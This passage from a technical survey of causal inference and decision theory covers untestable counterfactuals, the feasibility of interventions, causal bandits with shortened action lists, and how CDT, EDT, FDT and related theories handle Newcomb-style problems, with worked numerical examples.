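The estimated average benefit of counselling across all participants was between −1.3 and 1.6, too uncertain to show whether the programme should offer it. The estimated benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would naturally not have received counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who naturally would have. The programme should therefore reverse its usual decisions, even though it never learns anyone's type.

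### Claims that no experiment can test

The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 that nobody can observe counterfactuals, so researchers cannot check assumptions about them against data. He called such claims "metaphysical" and recommended that causal analysis stop at interventions. Raghavan and Bareinboim answer that experimenters can sample some counterfactual distributions, such as P(Y_x, X). This is a good argument against rejecting all counterfactuals, but their own results confirm Dawid's objection for a pair of outcomes like Y_x and Y_x'.

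De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, restates the objection with an example. Researchers randomly assign patients a dose t between 0 and 10 and measure a health score. At each dose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 sin(πt/14) and a standard deviation of 1, so the mean is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. One patient, Alice, received dose 4 and scored 5, well below the mean for that dose. The counterfactual question is what she would have scored with dose 6.

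The trial does not settle this, because it reveals the scores at each dose but not how one person's scores at different doses are related. De Lara gives three models that fit the trial equally well:

| Assumption about a patient's scores at the two doses | Alice's score with dose 6 |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank | 6.9 |
| The ranks are reversed, so the worst become the best | 12.6 |
| The scores are positively but imperfectly related | About 8.0 on average |

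All three models also make the same predictions about every other experiment on these variables. Recording inclinations would not help distinguish them, since no experiment can produce both of Alice's scores. A larger trial would estimate the averages more precisely but would not settle the disagreement about Alice.

Concepts like harm and individual fairness depend on such claims, so De Lara does not conclude that researchers should give them up. He proposes a way of writing causal models that separates the testable part from the assumption about individuals. An analyst can then change that assumption without changing any prediction about experiments, and readers can see that the analyst chose it.

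The disagreement about Alice does not affect the choice of dose for a new patient if only the expected score matters, because dose 6 has a higher average than dose 4 in all three models. The disagreement does matter to someone who wants to avoid making any individual worse off. Everyone does better with dose 6 if patients keep their rank, but if the ranks are reversed, the patients who did best with dose 4 do worse with dose 6.

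### Authority, time and permission

An act can have a well-defined effect in a causal model even when the agent cannot perform it. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield call this the intervention–feasibility gap in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*. In one of their examples, an alarm warns a human operator of a danger too late for them to respond. The operator does not abort the process, and a bad outcome follows. Setting "operator aborts" to true in the model prevents the outcome, but the operator could not have aborted in time, so this result does not show that they were to blame. Investigators should instead ask why there was so little time.

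Chakraborty and colleagues keep the ordinary causal model and add a description of which variables each agent controls, what the agent can observe, how much of its resources each action uses and when each action is permitted. An outcome is feasible for an agent only if a sequence of permitted actions would bring it about and the agent has enough resources to complete the sequence. Each action leaves fewer resources for later ones and may change which actions are possible next.

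Some outcomes are feasible only for a group. Suppose a system is under attack and pausing it requires approval from three of five people. In the model, the intervention "system is paused" prevents the loss, but none of the five controls that variable alone. Any three can pause the system together, but only while the approval period is open and only if each of them has the resources to approve.

If every action is free and always permitted, this account reduces to ordinary interventions on the variables the agent controls. In general, deciding whether a feasible sequence of actions of limited length exists is NP-complete. A proposed sequence is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case.

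Neither feasibility nor realizability implies the other. A physician may have the authority to give either of two treatments, but no experimenter can observe the same patient's response to both. Conversely, researchers might find it physically easy to record a physician's intended treatment and assign another at random, but the hospital might forbid them to overrule its physicians.

CTF-REALIZE takes the list of available actions as given and does not check whether they are permitted, so an experimenter should remove forbidden or unaffordable actions before running it. If researchers may ask physicians what they intend to do but may not change it, P(Y_x, X) passes the graphical test, but CTF-REALIZE reports failure. Park and Lee likewise state the experimental capabilities explicitly in their work on counterfactual actions.

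## Choosing where to intervene and what to leave alone

An agent often has several variables it could set, and must decide which to set and which to leave to whatever normally determines them. A physician, for example, may be able to choose a drug, a dose and a diet. Setting more variables can lead to a worse outcome, because the agent often doesn't know what values the extra ones would have had if left alone. If it did know, it could set them to those values and do no harm.

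### Why more control can make things worse

Park and Lee give a small model with two variables that an agent can set, X1 and X2, and a reward Y. The hidden variables U1 and U2 are independent fair coin tosses. Every variable is 0 or 1, and a ⊕ b is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same:

- X1 = U1
- X2 = X1 ⊕ U2
- Y = X2 ⊕ U2

An air conditioner that can both heat and cool fits these equations. Let X1 be the thermostat setting (1 for warm), U2 the weather (1 for warm), X2 whether the machine is running, and Y whether the room is warm. The machine runs exactly when the setting differs from the weather.

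If the agent sets the thermostat to warm and leaves the machine alone, then Y = 1 ⊕ U2 ⊕ U2 = 1, so the room is always warm. If the agent switches the machine on directly, then Y = 1 ⊕ U2, and the room is warm only when the weather is cold. Setting the thermostat as well makes no difference, because the machine no longer responds to it.

| What the agent sets | Best expected reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
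| X1 only | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Setting X2 stops it from responding to the weather, which the agent can't observe. Vassend argues for leaving a working computer alone for a similar reason, since intervening would remove its response to a hidden condition. If the agent could observe the weather, it would lose nothing by running the machine itself.

The best setting can also depend on context. Suppose the people in the room want it warm on some days and cool on others, regardless of the weather, and the agent knows what they want. The reward is now 1 when the room is as they want it. Suppose also that the weather is warm on a quarter of days. An agent that sets the thermostat to match their wishes and leaves the machine alone has an expected reward of 1.

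An agent that controls both variables does best by running the machine when people want warmth and turning it off when they want the room cool. Both choices work only in cold weather, so its expected reward is 0.75. The agent cannot improve on this with practice, because it never learns the day's weather. Over 10,000 days it loses 2,500 units of reward.

Bareinboim and colleagues call the general task mixed policy learning in their work on causal reinforcement learning. The agent decides whether to intervene or keep the natural policy, which variables to set, and which others to observe when choosing the values of the variables it sets.

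### Finding the candidates without knowing the payoffs

Lee and Bareinboim introduced structural causal bandits in 2018 to study the choice of which variables to set. Each arm of the bandit sets some of the variables, possibly none, to particular values. The agent knows the causal graph but not the equations or the payoffs. With n variables that can each be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, there are 3^n arms. The air conditioner example has two such variables and therefore 9 arms, while a system with nine has 19,683.

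The graph alone can rule out many of the possible interventions. A set of variables is a minimal intervention set if no smaller set within it is equivalent to it. Two sets are equivalent if dropping the extra variables never changes the expected reward, whatever their values and whichever model with that graph is true. The agent can check that a set is minimal by confirming that each member has a directed path to the reward that avoids the other members. The set {X1, X2} fails because X1 affects the reward Y only through X2, so the agent can remove that set's four arms, which leaves five.

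A minimal set is possibly optimal if there is at least one model with that graph in which its best arm has a strictly higher expected reward than the best arm of every other minimal set. Setting nothing fails this test for the air conditioner. There is no back-door path from X1 to Y, so

E[Y] = Σ_x1 P(x1) × E[Y | do(x1)].

This is an average of the rewards from setting X1, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Four arms remain, two for X1 and two for X2.

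We cannot narrow the list further from the graph alone. In the model above, setting X1 is best. But in another model with the same graph, X2 might not depend on X1, and Y might always equal X2. Setting X2 would then be best.

For larger graphs, Lee and Bareinboim found a test that works for any candidate set:

1. Delete all arrows into the candidate's variables, including two-headed ones. Keep only the reward and the variables that still affect it.
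2. Start a "territory" that contains only the reward. Add any variable that a two-headed arrow connects to the territory, and everything the territory's variables affect. Repeat until nothing new appears.
3. List the direct causes of the territory that lie outside it. These form its border. The candidate is possibly optimal exactly when the border is the candidate itself.

The air conditioner's graph has arrows from X1 to X2 and from X2 to Y, and a two-headed arrow between X2 and Y. The test gives:

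| Candidate | Territory | Border | Possibly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | X2, Y | X1 | No |
| X1 | X2, Y | X1 | Yes |
| X2 | Y | X2 | Yes |

Setting nothing is possibly optimal if the two-headed arrow connects X1 and Y instead, because the territory then contains all three variables and the border is empty. The only other possibly optimal set is X2. Setting X1 is no longer a candidate because its border is X2.

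The list can change again if the agent cannot set one of the variables. A physician can prescribe a drug, for example, but cannot directly set a patient's blood pressure. In one of Park and Lee's models with this second graph, setting nothing has an expected reward of 0.4375, the best value of X1 gives 0.525, and the best value of X2 gives 0.55. If the agent cannot set X2, it should redraw the graph without X2, with an arrow straight from X1 to Y, and repeat the test. Just crossing X2 off the original list would leave only the option of setting nothing, although setting X1 is better.

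The shortened list always contains an optimal arm if the graph is correct. Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, point out that an unnecessary arrow does less damage than a missing one. If the true graph has only an arrow from X to Y, adding a two-headed arrow returns the option of not intervening to the list, which requires some extra exploration. Leaving out an arrow that belongs in the graph could remove the best arm from the list.

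### Working from an incomplete graph

Passive data usually fit several graphs. Suppose A and B are correlated with Y and with each other, but are independent given Y. The arrows could run from A to Y to B, from B to Y to A, or from Y to both. They cannot run from both A and B into Y, because Y would then be a collider, and A and B would be independent without conditioning on Y. At most one of A and B affects Y, so the agent never needs to set both.

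Park and Lee's November 2026 paper extends the search to such cases by keeping every set that is possibly optimal in at least one graph that fits the data. The algorithm tries the possible directions of the uncertain arrows around the reward and the variables in a candidate set, discards inconsistent combinations and applies the border test to the rest. It treats two variables as possibly confounded unless the data rule this out. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of uncertain arrow ends.

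The resulting list contains an optimal arm whichever graph is true, but it may be longer than necessary. In the example with A and B, it includes the option of setting nothing. The agent could drop this option, because at least one of A and B does not affect Y, and setting that variable has the same result as setting nothing.

Park and Lee tested the method on six models with binary variables, running each learning algorithm 100 times for 50,000 rounds. The table gives the average regret with Thompson sampling for three of the models:

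| Model | Arms in total | Arms on the shortened list | Regret with all arms | Regret with the shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 11 | 199.6 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 243 | 89 | 970.2 | 625.3 |
| 3 | 19,683 | 54 | 4,929.9 | 31.0 |

The shortened list had the lowest average regret in all six models, both with Thompson sampling and with a second algorithm, KL-UCB, which picks the arm with the highest plausible payoff. But fewer arms do not always help. In the sixth model, KL-UCB did slightly worse with an intermediate list of 627 arms than with all 2,187.

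In these tests, the agent received the correct class of graphs and did not have to infer it from a limited sample. Inferring it also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than a numerical coincidence. The air conditioner example violates this assumption. Because the weather is a fair coin toss, whether the machine runs is independent of both the thermostat setting and the room's temperature. A search based on independences would therefore find no causal connection between the machine and the room's temperature.

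### Using data from another environment

Trying even a few actions can be expensive, so an agent may want to learn from experiments elsewhere. For example, a hospital might use another hospital's records, even though their patients differ. Park and Lee assume that the environments share a causal graph and that the agent knows which equations might differ between them.

The agent splits the expected reward of each action into factors, one for each group of variables that share hidden causes. It can take a factor from any environment where the relevant equations are the same as in its own, so different factors may come from different environments. A factor may also come from an experiment on a variable that the agent cannot set itself. If the data do not determine a factor, the agent can use bounds like those used for effects that passive data do not determine.

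In one of Park and Lee's examples, B affects A and the reward Y, A affects Y, and A and Y share a hidden cause. Researchers elsewhere have randomised B, but the equation for A may be different there. If the agent sets both A and B, this difference does not matter, and

P(A=a, Y=1 | do(b)) ≤ E[Y | do(a, b)] ≤ P(A=a, Y=1 | do(b)) + P(A≠a | do(b)),

where the probabilities come from the other environment. If the agent sets only B, the equation for A still matters, so the method gives no useful bounds.

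| Action | Bounds on expected reward | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| B=0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| B=1 | 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| A=0, B=0 | 0.17 to 1 | 1 |
| A=1, B=0 | 0.83 to 1 | 1 |
| A=0, B=1 | 0.30 to 0.79 | 0.545 |
| A=1, B=1 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.59 |

Setting A=1 and B=0 yields at least 0.83, so the agent can discard the last two actions without trying them.

Actions that the agent cannot perform are also informative. Having to set an extra variable can make the outcome worse, but having the option never lowers the best achievable reward, because the agent can decline to use it. So an upper bound on the reward of an agent that can set additional variables is also an upper bound for the original agent. In another of Park and Lee's examples, this reasoning lowered the upper bound for one action from 0.81 to 0.77.

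The learning algorithm tries each remaining action once, then repeatedly chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, after capping each estimate at that action's upper bound. Its expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. If an action's upper bound is below the best expected reward, the algorithm tries it at most twice on average. These guarantees require valid bounds, rewards between 0 and 1, a number of rounds fixed in advance, and independent rounds with unchanging payoffs.

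Park and Lee compared it with UCB, a standard algorithm that also uses optimistic estimates, in 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds:

| Model | Actions: all / possibly optimal / left after transfer | Regret: UCB with all actions | Regret: UCB with possibly optimal actions | Regret: transferred bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 / 6 / 4 | 247.1 | 94.8 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 27 / 7 / 4 | 248.6 | 132.7 | 32.2 |

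Part of the improvement comes from a different formula for the optimistic estimates. With that formula held fixed, discarding actions reduced regret from 38.1 to 13.0 in the first model and from 74.1 to 32.2 in the third.

In the second model, the transferred data ruled out no actions. The algorithm did better than UCB only when it used the upper bound from actions it could not perform, and without that bound its regret was 123.9. Its results also varied far more between runs than UCB's, with a standard deviation of 60.7 compared with 5.9.

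These tests favored the method because the agent knew the other environments' probabilities exactly and the equations were the same in every environment. The tests therefore do not show how well the method works with small samples or when the agent wrongly believes that an equation is shared.

### Sending different values along different arrows

Where counterfactual randomisation is possible, an agent can also choose among actions that send different values of a variable to different effects. In one of Park and Lee's examples, a physician and an AI tool both assess a patient from a health report. The hospital could give the physician a report of the patient's present condition and the tool a report of the condition expected after regular exercise.

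Such actions can outperform every ordinary intervention, as in a model that Park and Lee corrected in November 2026. W affects Z and Y, Z affects X, and X affects Y. A hidden variable H affects both Z and Y. The variables W and H each equal 1 with probability 0.1, and so do three independent noise terms, one each for Z, X and Y:

- Z = 1 if W and H differ, or if Z's noise is 1
- X = 1 if Z is 1, or if X's noise is 1
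- Y = 1 if an odd number of W, X, H and Y's noise are 1

The best ordinary intervention sets W=0 and X=1. The reward is then 1 whenever H and Y's noise are equal, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Now suppose the agent sends W=0 to Y but W=1 to Z, and leaves Z and X alone. There are two cases:

- If H=0, then Z and X are both 1, and Y is 1 unless its noise is 1. The expected reward is 0.9.
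- If H=1, then X is 1 only because of noise, with probability 0.19. Y is 1 when X and Y's noise are equal, so the expected reward is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.748.

The overall expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.748, or about 0.88. As with the air conditioner, the agent does better by leaving a variable free to respond to something the agent cannot see, because setting X directly stops it from responding to H.

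To shorten the list of such actions, Park and Lee require that the resulting reward distribution be realizable, meaning that an experimenter could physically sample from it. They then delete every arrow that carries a value chosen by the agent, leaving the two-headed arrows in place, and keep only the reward and the variables that still affect it. A minimal action is possibly optimal if the territory in this graph has an empty border. In the example, Z, X and Y remain and all belong to the territory, so the border is empty and the action passes this test.

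The extra actions are unnecessary if the reward shares no hidden cause with any of the variables that affect it. Setting all the direct causes of the reward to their best values is then optimal.

Otherwise, the extra actions slow learning. In simulations for Park and Lee's conference paper, a learner limited to ordinary interventions kept losing reward when the best action was a counterfactual one. When the best action was an ordinary intervention, it found that action faster than a learner with the larger choice, because it had fewer actions to try. The November paper replaces the original action counts and regret figures, but the continuing loss follows from the payoffs. In the example above, that loss is about 0.06 per round, or 650 over 10,000 rounds.

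The shortened list is guaranteed to contain an optimal action, provided the agent knows the graph and can carry out every realizable action. The hospital, for example, would have to be able to change the report the AI tool receives without changing the one the physician reads. Park and Lee acknowledge that ethical, safety or technical constraints may rule out such actions.

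## Judging the decision rule when others predict the agent

An intervention on an act cuts the act off from its causes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already examined those causes, so an agent that sets only its act must treat the prediction as fixed. The agent could instead consider the effects of setting an earlier cause, such as the intention behind the act or the rule that produced it. A rule that tells agents to choose as if they were intervening must therefore also specify what to intervene on.

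### Four places to intervene

Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, describes three ways to represent an agent's options in a causal graph. The agent can set its action, its "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions), or the output of the abstract algorithm it runs. In each case the agent intervenes on the chosen variable in the ordinary way, so it treats that variable as unrelated to everything except its effects.

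Other authors add an earlier intention and a decision rule, or policy, which specifies an act for each possible observation. The table shows what each choice implies for Newcomb's problem, where m is again the agent's credence that the million is in the box. The lower rows assume that the predictor would be right 99% of the time whichever value the agent set.

| What the agent sets | Arrows from it | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
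|---|---|---|---|
| The act | To the payoff only | $1,000,000 × m | $1,000,000 × m + $1,000 |
| An intention formed before the prediction | To the prediction and the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The circuitry or rule that the predictor examined | To the prediction and the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The output of the algorithm | To the predictor's simulation and the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Only an agent that sets its act should take both boxes. A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table, because rebuilding one's circuitry before a brain scan would change the scan. But the scan is over by the time the agent faces the boxes, so changing its circuitry then cannot alter what the predictor saw. On this view, the lower rows describe options that the agent may have had before the scan.

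### Setting an earlier intention

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn, a committed two-boxer since 1976, argues that even causal decision theorists should one-box. His argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. The reward depends only on a brain scan that detects the intention. By noon the scan is over, so drinking the toxin will only make the person sick. Anyone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention.

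Spohn's solution gives the decision and the act separate nodes in the graph. If the agent decides before midnight, its intention causes both the scan result and the drinking. The reward outweighs the sickness, so the agent should decide to drink. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. He draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem, with arrows from the intention to both the prediction and the act, and concludes that the agent should one-box.

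An ordinary decision graph leaves out the agent's intention. When Spohn removes the intention, he adds an arrow from the act to the prediction to record that the two had a common cause. He stresses that this arrow does not represent backwards causation. But the arrow remains when the agent deletes all arrows into the act, so the calculation favours one-boxing.

The result depends on the direction of the added arrow. Under Spohn's general rule for removing a common cause, the new arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. Deleting the arrows into the act would then remove the new arrow, and two-boxing would again be better by $1,000. Spohn makes an exception for decisions, so that the arrow always starts at the act. He argues that the timing of the intention's other effects is irrelevant to the causal structure, and that only this exception keeps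 the information about the common cause in every case. This is a good reason to record the correlation, but it does not show that an agent should use the correlation when choosing, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about.

Spohn also considers the objection that an agent in Newcomb's problem may first hear about the boxes after the prediction has been made. He replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and may discover this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The agent does not choose a commitment it discovers this way, and if it discovers none, it is too late to influence the prediction.

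Schwarz gives a causal theorist's reply in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent who knew about the boxes before the prediction would bind itself to one-box, turning its future self into an automaton. When the boxes arrive, this agent takes one box without deciding to, because it is only carrying out a plan. Schwarz therefore thinks a rational agent might end up one-boxing but could not rationally decide to.

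### Setting a rule for every observation

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a second layer of variables to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable has a "mechanism" that determines how it responds to its causes, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's mechanism depends on the agent's rule. An agent can therefore intervene on the rule, as well as condition or intervene on the decision.

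In a version of the problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing the money there. As in the earlier game with visible contents, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. An agent that follows either theory can expect an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that takes only the million when it is there, and the $1,000 otherwise, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

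To choose this rule, an agent must compare whole rules and must also ignore what it has just seen. If it compared rules while taking the visible million as given, two-boxing would come out ahead again. MacDermott and colleagues call theories "updateless" if they evaluate rules without conditioning on observations. They combine this distinction with three ways of calculating expected utility, which are conditioning, intervening on physical variables and intervening on logical ones. This gives six theories:

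| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Functional, with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

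Treating the prediction as a response to the rule also removes a contradiction. An agent could adopt a rule to one-box exactly when the million is absent. No predictor could then forecast its actual choice correctly, but one could still correctly forecast what the agent would do on seeing the million.

Schwarz argues that a disposition to one-box is not better in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would *two-box* in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the revenge, but the million goes to those with the two-boxing disposition. Suppose both predictors are right 99% of the time. A one-boxing disposition is then worth $990,000 in the original problem and $11,000 in the revenge, while a two-boxing disposition is worth $11,000 in the original and $991,000 in the revenge. An agent that will face one of the two problems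 should prefer the one-boxing disposition only if the original is at least slightly more likely than the revenge.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the original problem is much closer to everyday life, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, morality and their reputations. If so, keeping a promise may already have the highest expected utility under CDT. The reader still has a fair point about which dispositions benefit people, but it depends on facts about the world rather than on the logic of choice.

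### Setting the output of an algorithm

Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend functional decision theory (FDT) in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An FDT agent considers which output of its decision function would give the best outcome. If the same function also runs elsewhere, for instance in a predictor's simulation, the agent supposes that the function's output changes there too. Levinstein and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence and say it is logical rather than causal.

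The prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin shows how this differs from setting a physical rule. Two agents who reason in the same way choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If c is an agent's credence that its twin will cooperate, the expected value under CDT is 3c for cooperating and 3c + 1 for defecting, so CDT recommends defecting. An FDT agent compares a world in which the shared function outputs "cooperate", where it gets 3, with one in which the function outputs "defect", where it gets 1, so it cooperates.

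Salamon points out that an agent that sets its own circuitry would cooperate only if that circuitry physically caused the other agent to cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction between rules. Updateless CDT recommends defecting because intervening on the physical copy of one agent's rule does not change the twin's copy.

FDT also differs from EDT. In a case that Levinstein and Soares call XOR Blackmail, a house may have termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An accurate predictor who knows whether the house has termites sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. Once the owner has the letter, paying is strong evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends it. FDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether the house has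 termites.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor is perfect. If the owner's function outputs "pay", the letter arrives whenever there are no termites, and the expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it outputs "refuse", the expected loss is $10,000. Refusing is therefore the right choice under FDT, as it is under CDT.

In Death in Damascus, Death has perfectly forecast whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait there. The traveller values survival at $1,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1. Under CDT, a traveller who is 90% sure of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But as the traveller becomes more inclined to flee, Death becomes more likely to be in Aleppo. In Joyce's treatment, deliberation ends at a credence of 0.5005 in staying, where the two acts have equal value and either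 is permissible. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be in the same city as the agent whatever its decision function outputs, so it stays and saves the dollar.

A causal theorist can reply that the twin has already chosen, or will choose independently, so cooperating gives up 1 unit of utility whatever the twin does. Another problem is that FDT requires the agent to imagine something logically impossible, since a function that outputs "defect" on a given input cannot output "cooperate" on the same input. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of FDT needs an account of such suppositions and a criterion for when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same.

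MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem, because nobody can yet say how, even in principle, an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know. Researchers could estimate the effects of physical rules by assigning them to agents at random, but no comparable experiment exists for the output of a mathematical function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only correlations between rules and outcomes.

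The agreement between these theories also limits what Newcomb's problem can prove. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, share Lewis's view that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but it doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act.

### Choosing repeatedly

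Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, model repeated choice with a hidden state that can influence both the agent's acts and its observations. They show that CDT has only one natural extension to repeated choice, while EDT has two, because an evidential agent can condition either on its next act (action-evidential) or on all the acts that its policy prescribes for the rest of its life (policy-evidential).

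A causal agent could likewise set its next act or all its future acts, but its forecast of the next observation would be the same:

P(e | h, do(policy)) = P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ_s P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a),

where h is the history so far, a the next act, e the next observation and s the hidden state. Acts that the agent sets by intervention carry no evidence about the hidden state, and later acts cannot affect an earlier observation. "Setting a policy" here means setting each act that it prescribes. It does not mean setting a rule that a predictor has already examined, so the result is compatible with the difference between CDT and updateless CDT.

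Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two forms of EDT with a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Half the population has it. Seeing a doctor lowers utility by 4 and removes the parasite, which otherwise lowers utility by 10. Among people who skip the doctor, all the healthy ones meet a kitten, but only 20% of the infected ones do. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit of utility, and 80% of infected people who meet one pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people.

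| Theory | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Pets a kitten if it meets one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | No |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | No |
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | Yes |

Only the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that it expects not to pet a kitten if it meets one, and takes this as a sign of good health before any kitten has appeared.

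But the figures also depend on how the model treats infected people who meet no kitten. They still perform an idle second act, which matches the policy only half the time, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of this group. If the idle act always matched the policy, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go. The example shows that the two forms of EDT can disagree, but the expected response to the kitten alone does not explain why.

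EDT and CDT differ in two sequential versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent that considers the opaque box as likely to be full as empty expects only $501,000 without the contract, so it signs and then one-boxes, for $700,000. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to sign and expect $990,000. In the other version, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing. Evidential agents decline because they know they would take both boxes after looking, a plan they value at no more than $501,000. A causal agent is indifferent to looking.

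### Making a whole population follow a rule

Much of this dispute is about which agents do best, and the answer depends on how one compares them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) has the theories compete in a simulated evolutionary environment. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes using E[U_d], the average utility that would result if everyone followed rule d. This measure is meant for a policy-maker who could influence how people decide, for example through education.

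Sjölander's causal models include one variable for the rule an agent follows and another for the agent's beliefs, which separates what agents believe from what is true. Each agent corresponds to one complete setting of the background variables. EDT and CDT keep their usual formulas, E[U | A=a] and E[U_a], and the agent averages over the population as it believes it to be. Sjölander proposes personal decision theory (PDT), under which an agent instead chooses the act a with the highest expected U_a for itself, according to its beliefs about itself.

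Sjölander makes two assumptions about all three rules. The first is that agents have whatever correct beliefs their rule requires. Under EDT and CDT, these are beliefs about population averages. Under PDT, every agent knows exactly what utility it would get from each act. The second assumption is that a rule affects utility only through the act it selects. Sjölander proves three theorems:

1. If the first assumption holds, EDT selects the same act for everyone, and so does CDT.
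2. If both hold, CDT does at least as well as any rule that selects the same act for everyone. It therefore does at least as well as EDT.
3. If both hold, PDT does at least as well as any other rule.

In the smoking lesion, a population that followed EDT would abstain and average −35, while one that followed CDT would smoke and average −25. A population that followed PDT would also average −25, because everyone gains 10 by smoking. PDT does better than CDT only when different acts are best for different people.

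### How much personal decision theory assumes

The proof of the third theorem is short. Under PDT, each agent gets the highest utility that any of its acts could give it. If A_d is the act that an agent would perform under another rule d, then

E[U_PDT] − E[U_d] = E[max_a U_a − U_{A_d}] ≥ 0.

No agent can do better than its own best act, so no rule can have a higher average. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that agents know their own responses, because an agent with that knowledge can choose well just by picking the larger number.

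Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the other 40% get the reverse. CDT tells everyone to smoke, which gives an average utility of 0.6, while PDT achieves 1. Now suppose that members of each group correctly identify their own group only with probability r. The average under PDT is then r, so PDT does worse than CDT if r is below 0.6.

The theorem therefore compares agents with different information. Followers of CDT know only averages, but Lewis's version of CDT uses everything the agent believes about how outcomes depend on its own acts. An agent that knew its own responses would give probability 1 to the true dependency hypothesis, and would choose the same act under Lewis's formula as under PDT. Sjölander suspects that some authors may have understood CDT in this personal way, but he found no clear statement of it. Lewis's definition of a dependency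 hypothesis comes close to such a statement.

Experiments also cannot fully supply this knowledge. In the casino, the counterfactual rule wins 45% of the time by using the gambler's inclination. A gambler following PDT would have to know whether each machine was about to pay out, and would win between 45% and 60% of the time, depending on how often both machines would have paid the same gambler. No experiment can measure that overlap if each gambler can play only one machine per round.

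### Newcomb's problem as a question of policy

In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may respond to the agent's decision rule as well as to traits such as age and education. The rule then affects the payoff through both the prediction and the act. This violates the second assumption, so PDT is no longer guaranteed to be the best rule.

Let x be the small prize and z the large one. A population that follows rule d has an average payoff of

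E[U_d] = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − P(the predictor forecasts two-boxing under d)).

CDT and PDT both recommend two-boxing, while EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander assumes that rules which prescribe the same act for everyone lead to the same predictions, so CDT and PDT have the same average payoff. (The sentence introducing the two-boxing result in Sjölander's paper names EDT where the equation has PDT, but the proof confirms the equation.)

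Let Δ be the amount by which adopting CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. The average payoff under CDT minus the average under EDT is then x − zΔ, so CDT does better exactly when

Δ < x / z.

For the usual prizes, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

| Increase in two-boxing forecasts (Δ) | CDT's average payoff minus EDT's |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
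| 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| 0.98 | −$979,000 |

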